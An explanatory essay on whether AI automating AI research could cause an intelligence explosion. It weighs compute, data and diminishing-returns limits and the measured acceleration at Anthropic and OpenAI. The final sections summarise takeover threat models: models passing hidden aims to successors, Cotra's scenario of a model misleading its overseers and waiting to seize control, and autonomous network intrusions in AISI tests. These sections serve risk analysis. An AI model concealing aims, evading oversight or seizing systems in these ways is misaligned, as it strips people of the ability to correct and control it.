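Even if researchers could test ideas with little compute, the ideas might only be useful in large training runs. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a tiny training run of 10^15 calculations, the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result. In a run 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10^23 calculations, about the size of a large run in recent years, a modern Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as the LSTM.

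Most of that gain came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The gains grew because developers kept making training runs larger, so some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from using a few old ones on more hardware. Estimates of the growth exponent r count those gains as the result of research effort, which makes them too high for a world in which compute stays fixed.

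Forethought concedes in a 2026 article on data bottlenecks that this could block a software explosion altogether. If software progress would have been half as fast on fixed compute, r is half as large. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite would then fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the threshold of 1. Forethought's own best guess of 1.2 already includes a deduction for this effect, so halving it would count part of the effect twice.

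Cunningham and colleagues model the extreme case in an appendix. In their example, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the software and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better software adds nothing until the developer has more chips, however capable the AI researchers designing it are.

Ho thinks AI researchers might get around this constraint by finding many improvements that work at any scale, or designs that do much better on the same compute. He suspects that such ideas are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that hardly anyone had a reason to look. Companies that expected to have more compute every year looked for methods that would use it well. A developer limited to the same chips would look for different methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets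 already do to some extent.

The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. The largest runs in the experiment used about 10^18 calculations, so the figure of 20,000 comes from extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs. He also thinks that software has been improving faster than most estimates of r assumed, which would push r back up. He finds an explosion less likely than he did before, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year of automating AI research at about 15%. Although Davidson argues differently, his estimate of 10–40% for a similar event includes Ho's.

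### The step that nobody speeds up

Research has many steps, and AI will not speed up all of them equally. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for computer programs, gives the consequence. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

If AI makes 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes only about 9 times faster. Even if AI does that 90% instantly, the job goes only 10 times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as before. The compute formula with ρ = −1 expresses the same relationship, with compute as the part that does not speed up.

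If a new model takes six months, three for research and three for the main training run, instant research would only halve the total. To speed up further, the developer has to shorten the training run or improve the existing model without repeating it. Ord showed that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but allows very fast growth.

Steps that only people can do limit the acceleration, but there may be fewer of them with each generation of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology. It produces more AI research for the same compute, and it shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. By Amdahl's law, a human share of 10% limits the speed-up to 10 times, and a share of 1% limits it to 100 times. If every doubling of the technology halves the human share, the limit doubles too and never stops the acceleration,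 but if the share gets stuck at 5%, research never goes more than 20 times faster.

The model deliberately leaves out compute bottlenecks, so it shows only the point at which AI labour can replace human labour. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks would slow the rest. The task most likely to stay hard is choosing what to research, which Anthropic reports as a weakness of its own models.

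### Data and real-world experience

Current language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the internet will not supply enough new text to sustain even the current pace of progress. Critics add that text is no substitute for experience, and that AI would need years of records from every kind of job before it could do most of the world's work.

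Forethought replies that AI would not need most of this experience until later. An explosion would begin inside a data centre, with AI doing AI research, where it can test whether a change helps. It could discover a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. That method could also work for other kinds of work, just as the same learning program, AlphaZero, mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is no good at Go. If 1,000 people in an occupation then recorded themselves at work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought expects AI to learn most jobs in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, though it acknowledges that companies might refuse to share the data that gives them an advantage.

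Data could still run short inside the loop. Developers now improve training data largely by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best people, that source runs out. AI would then have to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking longer about each one or practising on problems whose answers it can check.

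Training data on new techniques is also scarce. Models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs people wrote about it. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no comparable material to train on. The system could then match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the ones it invented.

Forethought thinks that these problems would slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating. If two successive improvements would otherwise take 4 months and 1 month, they might take 6 months and 6 weeks. The second is still much faster than the first, and Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long. This assumes that the problems slow each improvement by about the same factor. That seems right for the loss of human examples, which happens once, but it is less clear for making new ones. If more advanced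 work is also harder to check, good data will become harder to produce with every generation, and this will affect r in the same way as ideas getting harder to find.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paid for a study that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. He reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that better data accounted for more of the improvement in models' initial training than better designs did. Most of the better data came from improving filters and generating text with AI, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. An AI that could do their job could presumably do this too. But Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives only a one-time boost, while the data for later stages of training may be easier to expand and automate.

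A lack of data may be a bigger obstacle before the explosion than during it. AI can learn from plenty of computer code, but there is little record of how good researchers choose what to try next. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the point at which AI takes over the research (premise 1 of the argument).

### Diminishing returns

A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, disputes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It compares machine design to chess, where extra computing power adds less and less skill. If machine design works the same way, each improvement helps only a little with the next. For example, if intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would reach only about T × log T after a time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. According to the post, nobody knows whether machine design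 is like chess, but people who predict an explosion have to show that it isn't.

One difficulty with this argument is that the shape of the curve depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much in their games. If a program gains 400 rating points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against its original version grow exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so a claim that it grows slowly means little without an estimate of how much each unit adds to research.

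Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem because the scale of capability cancels out when they multiply the links of the loop together. But the case for an explosion also has a measurement problem. Chan and colleagues point out that estimates of r for AI research use the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on the compute needed to run a model. Nobody knows whether research reduces both equally.

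In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) uses data to estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They estimated that each point of capability adds 9%, against a threshold of 15%, but they based the 9% on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If those figures applied at Anthropic, each point would add 2–4%, and the loop would be roughly 3 to 7 times too weak. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from how far one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity gains.

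Naam also doubts that a company can make up for weak models by running many of them, and argues this at more length in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues describe a July 2026 experiment by METR that gives this view some support. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but almost no more after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and a better model might find improvements that this one missed.

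Patel thinks this is about to happen. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith quotes Patel's comparison with mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to follow because it also has results that a computer can check and many easy improvements that nobody has had time to make. Mathematics shows how suddenly AI can become good at research, which makes premise 1 more plausible. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because testing a proof doesn't require a large training run, and easy improvements can run out.

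Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But progress can speed up despite diminishing returns if a company spends more on it. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress was speeding up while each unit of it cost more. If the acceleration depends on rising budgets, it will end when budgets stop rising.

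### Which limits would stop a takeoff

Three of these limits could stop an acceleration on fixed hardware: software may need ever larger training runs, experiments may have to grow with those runs, and ideas may get harder to find faster than AI labour grows. Scale dependence is the most serious, because even Forethought accepts that it could push r below 1. A step that only people can do would also stop the acceleration if its share of the work stopped shrinking. Long training runs and the loss of human-made data would probably only delay it.

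A fast takeoff is possible even if the acceleration stops. With ρ = −0.4, the value from manufacturing, a thousandfold increase in research labour still makes software progress almost five times as fast. A year at that pace would bring nearly five years of progress at today's rate. Diminishing returns would eventually slow progress, but much of that gain could come first.

Hardware also doesn't stay fixed for long. In the compute formula, the maximum pace is proportional to K, so doubling a developer's chips doubles its maximum pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. If compute is the binding limit, a software explosion would stall and then continue about as fast as companies can make chips and build data centres. The takeoff would then last years instead of months, unless AI also learned to speed up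 that work.

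## How far AI has sped up AI research so far

AI already speeds up AI research, but nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved without it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, such as how much code people produce, how well models do on set tasks and how quickly new models improve.

These figures can differ a lot for the same company. Making researchers four times as fast does not make models improve four times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for compute. In a note of 8 July, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research and development as a whole to go twice as fast.

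### Code and reported productivity

Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged. That month, the company released a tool that lets the model write and edit whole files. By May 2026, Claude's share was above 80%, and the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and METR's note suggests several reasons. AI may use more than twice as much code as a person would for the same job. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code they would never have written before and that is worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. If an engineer now produces twice as much ordinary code, and the rest of the eightfold output is worth a tenth as much per line, the total value of the work is 2.6 times what it was.

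Staff estimates are lower. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as with no AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls this very unlikely.

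METR criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report as weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a later survey, four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026) cites this result in a July note reviewing such measures, and finds them all hard to convert into an estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

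In METR's controlled trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggested a speed-up, but the method had become unreliable. Developers had started avoiding tasks they might have to do without AI, so the newer data probably left out the work where AI helped most.

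### Tasks with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must speed it up as much as possible while the code still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

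This is strong evidence that models have become very good at one part of the work, making code run faster when someone else has set that goal. It is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train its real models. Expert engineers have already spent years improving the code that trains those models, so there is much less waste to remove, and faster code does not help with choosing what to train.

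The NanoGPT contest is closer to real research, because people have already found many of the improvements. METR (2026) reports that by April 2026, AI agents had been credited with four recent records in the contest. Developers have also used ideas from the contest in large models. But AI systems may have seen the relevant tricks in their training data, so it is hard to tell whether they discovered an improvement or recalled it.

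METR's time horizons cover a broader range of tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that pace would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

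The 27 hours are the time a person needs for the task, and a model may need far less. The model fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it could be left unsupervised on three days of work. The tasks also mostly involve software, which suits current training methods. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, and this works best where a computer can check the answer.

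### Choosing what to try

The abilities that matter most for premise 1 are harder to test. Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

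In all 129 moments, the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so a model could score well simply by suggesting something else. When the researcher's choice was already strong, the model's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. A strong choice is hard to beat, so this doesn't prove that the model's judgement was poor. Combining the two figures into an overall comparison would require knowing how often researchers go wrong. The increase from 51% to 64% on the same moments is more informative than either figure.

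Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) compares models with people more directly, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, which separates the choice of experiments from the skill of running them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

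If that result holds for work at a leading company, compute is less of a bottleneck, because better choices get more out of the same chips. It also suggests that research taste is an ordinary skill that models can acquire. However, the result comes from only eight tasks, and the experts had not spent months working with the models, as a company's own researchers have.

METR found much weaker judgement on other tasks. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results probably differ from those in *TasteVal* because choosing experiments towards a given goal eventually produces a measurable result. The value of a new test depends on what its users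 need to know, and there is no score to show that an idea was bad.

In one Anthropic project, agents based on Claude studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

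### METR's assessment of Anthropic

As AI gets better at research tasks, new models should eventually improve faster. METR looked for this speedup at Anthropic over eleven weeks from August to October 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

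The main measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's scores for its older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

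The result also depends on how one draws the trend lines. In April, Anthropic had published a similar trend that ended with Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that moving the break in the trend from one model to the next more than doubled the apparent acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a single jump when Mythos arrived and a steeper line afterwards, which also fitted quite well.

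| How the trend is drawn | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and then a steeper line | 1.63 times |
| Anthropic in April, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Anthropic in April, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |

Every version shows some acceleration, but the largest figure rests on a two-month gap between models and deserves little weight. The newer internal models also make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step up with no change in the rate of progress. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

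Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. METR's comparison period already includes that change, but another new method could have caused a later acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

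If AI caused 80% of an increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. With the lower figure of 1.4, it multiplied the pace by about 1.3. Either is a large effect for a technology that wrote almost none of Anthropic's code two years earlier. But the 80% figure is a judgement based partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment and was free to share its main conclusions, but readers still have to trust its judgement more than METR would like. Publishing everything might not settle the question either, since METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible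 interpretations.

### The early-warning threshold

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assesses what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

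Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

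The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A threshold that depends on such a number leaves the company a lot of room to decide when the threshold has been crossed. Outsiders learned how close the estimate was to the threshold only because Anthropic gave METR access.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence, OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later train it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. Pachocki released the measurements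 because he considers progress at prediction the key to advances in AI.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct continuation had been growing by about 2% a year, and then grew by about 17% a year. Standard scaling laws predict smaller gains over time.

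A feedback loop could produce a sevenfold acceleration, but so could OpenAI's recovery from an earlier setback. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company in that position would improve sharply as it applied its backlog of human ideas and used its idle compute. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks that anyone who credits AI should first rule it out. The timing fits gw's account well, but we cannot distinguish between the two causes using the published losses.

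Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Lorica (2026) gives an example from OpenAI in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap due largely to post-training.

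The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but the broad capability indexes did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have since hypothesized that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better answers. Until someone explains the gap, the fall in loss is weak evidence that models as a whole are improving seven times as fast.

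### Faster research and a closed loop

All these measurements are of people and AI working together. In a closed loop, AI would choose the research, carry it out, train the successor and check the result without needing a person at any step. Anthropic has not reached that point. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though Anthropic researchers reported "signs of life".

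AI research can speed up a great deal before it is fully automated. If people only choose research directions and AI does everything else, each person can direct far more work. Full automation would not necessarily make research faster. A fully automated laboratory that chose worse projects could make slower progress than a team of people and AI, and a company might still prefer it because it cost less.

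Whether an acceleration is self-sustaining depends on how the pace changes over time, regardless of who does the work. On the Epoch index, every doubling of software efficiency adds about the same number of points, so a straight line means steady percentage growth. A one-off improvement in research tools would make the line steeper once, and it would then stay straight. A self-sustaining loop would keep making it steeper. For example, progress might run at 2 times the old pace with one generation of models, 3 times with the next and 5 times with the one after, with no increase in staff or compute.

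The published data show one change in slope. METR compared two straight lines, and one year of data after the break is too little to tell whether the second line is the start of a curve. Time horizons don't settle the question either, because METR changed the tasks while the doubling time fell from about seven months to four and then to 3.6.

The curve is even harder to interpret because Anthropic kept adding chips throughout. Even if the growth in chips did not speed up, it contributed to progress in both periods. Testing for a self-sustaining loop would require knowing how fast software improved apart from that contribution, and whether that rate rose with each new model. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress would help answer both questions directly, but it redacted them.

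*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is consistent with a feedback loop that is gaining strength, but also with a few more one-off gains.

### What informed people expect

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the easiest tasks are usually automated first, so a rise in the automated share of the work from 1% to 26% is little help in predicting how long the last 10% will take.

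Jack Clark gave a longer timeline in a 4 May post that Futu quotes, estimating a 60% chance by the end of 2028. He sees internal evidence that others do not, but he also helps run a company that benefits when people expect its products to become very powerful.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so suddenly in mathematics.

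The researcher Ege Erdil remains more sceptical. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Recent experience gives some reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But an underestimate of this year's speed-up is not evidence that it will sustain itself. Clark and Erdil also disagree less than their forecasts suggest, because Clark's 60% is for AI that builds its own successor, while Erdil's 20% also requires that successor to surpass every human expert. A model could train its successor in 2028 and still produce one only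 slightly better than people would have built.

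## How a rapid gain in capability could end human control

Suppose the loop works and, within months, a developer has a successor far better at research than any person. People would lose control only if the successor also pursued aims its makers did not intend (premise 3) and turned its ability into power before anyone could respond (premise 4).

### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

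Current models occasionally act against their makers' intentions. If models build their successors, those faults might become more or less common with each generation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. After ten generations, the rate would be about 1 in 10 if each generation doubled it, or about 1 in 10 million if each halved it. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for leading models. Shorter generations would also leave less time to find out. Ten generations take two and a half years at three months each, but ten weeks at one week each.

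*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some evidence that faults can build up when a model repeatedly trains on its own answers, a process called self-distillation. The researchers started with aligned models and used the models' own safe answers, but the models became misaligned over several rounds. A developer who had inspected only the first model would have seen nothing wrong. However, the researchers have only an initial hypothesis about the cause, and self-distillation is a small part of how a company builds a new model. A company could also test and retrain the model between rounds.

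Inspecting the training data may not be enough either. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) builds on work by Cloud and colleagues, published in *Nature*, on how language models pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. If a successor learns from text its predecessor wrote, removing visibly bad examples could leave these signals in place. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring how far a model drifts from its intended aims in each cycle of self-improvement. That would help with gradual drift if the measurements cover the kind of drift that occurs.

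Successor models could be corrupted, as Ord worries, even without drift. A model that already had its own aims could deliberately pass them on while it wrote the training code, chose the data and graded the results. It might need to succeed only once, because the next model would share its aims and have the same reason to pass them on. People could go back to an earlier model only if they noticed the problem and knew which generation was the last sound one.

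Training could give a model such aims and teach it to hide them. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex by rewarding it when people approve of its work. Because people make mistakes, a misleading answer sometimes earns more approval than an honest one. If Alex understands how its training works, it earns the most reward by misleading people when that helps and appearing safe otherwise. Its good behaviour in the laboratory is then weak evidence of what it will do once people can no longer correct it. If Magma catches Alex trying to seize control and penalises it, Alex may only learn to wait for a better opportunity.

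Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race ahead without pausing, this kind of training keeps producing more capable models, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She chose the first and last to make the problem clear, without claiming they are true. Her argument is therefore more useful for explaining how a careless company could end up with a misaligned successor than for estimating how likely that is.

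### When people cannot check the work in time

Inherited faults would matter less if people reliably caught them, but Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. If a company merges eight times as much code and the same people review all of it in the same hours, they have an eighth as much time per line.

Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, based on Claude, that reads proposed changes to its code. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Those bugs were accidental, and it would be harder to find a fault that another model had hidden on purpose. A reviewer built from the same model might also share that model's aims.

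People may also approve work they do not understand. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release someone on bail after an opaque computer program has labelled the person "high-risk". He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people would find it much harder to contradict a superhuman AI about the safety of its more capable successor.

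Some people at AI companies therefore want AI to do the alignment research as well. Conitzer welcomes some help from AI, but considers full automation almost a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work that people did. Any mistake in that work would affect everything that followed. He doubts that people are ready for this step, because over the past two years leading models have failed in new ways that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated.

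A developer could instead hand over the work gradually, with people checking each generation while they can still understand it. That might work well in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the developer would have to pause development between generations to make time for the checks.

### Why speed makes mistakes harder to correct

Ord attributes four dangers to recursive self-improvement, including corrupted successors. Another is that risks grow faster than safeguards, because computers can often test the results of capability research, which makes that research easier to speed up than a company's deliberations or the public's understanding of events.

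Each release may also bring a larger jump in capability. If a company releases a model every four months and progress becomes five times faster, each release would contain twenty months of progress at the old pace. A fault that would have caused a minor scandal in a weaker model released in between might instead first appear in a model capable of enormous damage.

The remaining danger Ord describes is that the winner takes all. If self-improvement widens the gap between the leading system and the next best, nobody else may have a system strong enough to oppose it. Faults in the leading system, or bad decisions by the people who control it, would then be much more serious.

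A more general argument from speed doesn't require any AI system to want power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, written in 2024 by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, goes as follows ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future):

1. AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, other technologies and society.
2. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
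3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no meaningful part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

"Rapid change" could mean that AI systems act faster than the people they replace, or that companies develop new AI systems unusually quickly. AI might also speed up the invention of other technologies, such as weapons, or the rate at which technology changes society. These need not happen together. For example, a company could develop a new model every week while weapons and society changed no faster than before.

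People could lose control because AI keeps advancing while they respond. The amount of progress in that time equals the pace of progress multiplied by the response time. A response that takes six months arrives after six months of progress at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, it would arrive after the equivalent of five years. AI Impacts compares this to a car, which keeps moving while the driver reacts, however good the brakes are.

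AI could also shorten the response time, as AI Impacts acknowledges. If it cut that time from six months to three weeks, then even if AI advanced ten times as fast as it does today, people would respond after only about seven months' worth of progress at today's pace. Some work, such as finding and repairing software faults, could speed up that much. Political decisions are harder to speed up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

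AI Impacts lists other objections. AI may not accelerate progress more than other technologies have, and the argument seems to apply to many technologies that people have little reason to fear. Civilisations may also survive mainly for reasons other than deliberate steering, in which case losing the ability to steer would matter less. Finally, a prediction as extreme as the destruction of humanity should need strong evidence.

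The last claim in the argument, that speed leads to catastrophe, is the weakest. AI systems with good aims might leave people well off even if events moved too fast for people to direct. Expecting catastrophe therefore requires a reason besides speed, and misalignment is an obvious candidate. Speed makes misalignment more dangerous because people get fewer chances to correct it.

### How capability could become power

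A misaligned model that only answers questions can do limited harm by itself. To take over, it would have to gain control of things that matter, and computer systems are the easiest to reach. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulation, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

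AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI gave the models only a goal, and they did their own security research to reach it.

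The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team or defending AI responded to the attack. One of the usual protections was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September onwards. A setup error also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. However, Zorz notes that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

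The test is strong evidence that a model can get through a well-secured network on its own when no one is actively defending it. A takeover would be much harder, because an AI system would have to keep control of many different networks while people tried to remove it. But the models progressed from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in about eight months, so a larger attack may not stay this difficult for long. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

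In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might seize computers across the internet and keep running them as a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was extrapolating from an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. He imagined a swarm about as misaligned as those agents, which the incident gave evidence for, but more capable, which was a forecast.

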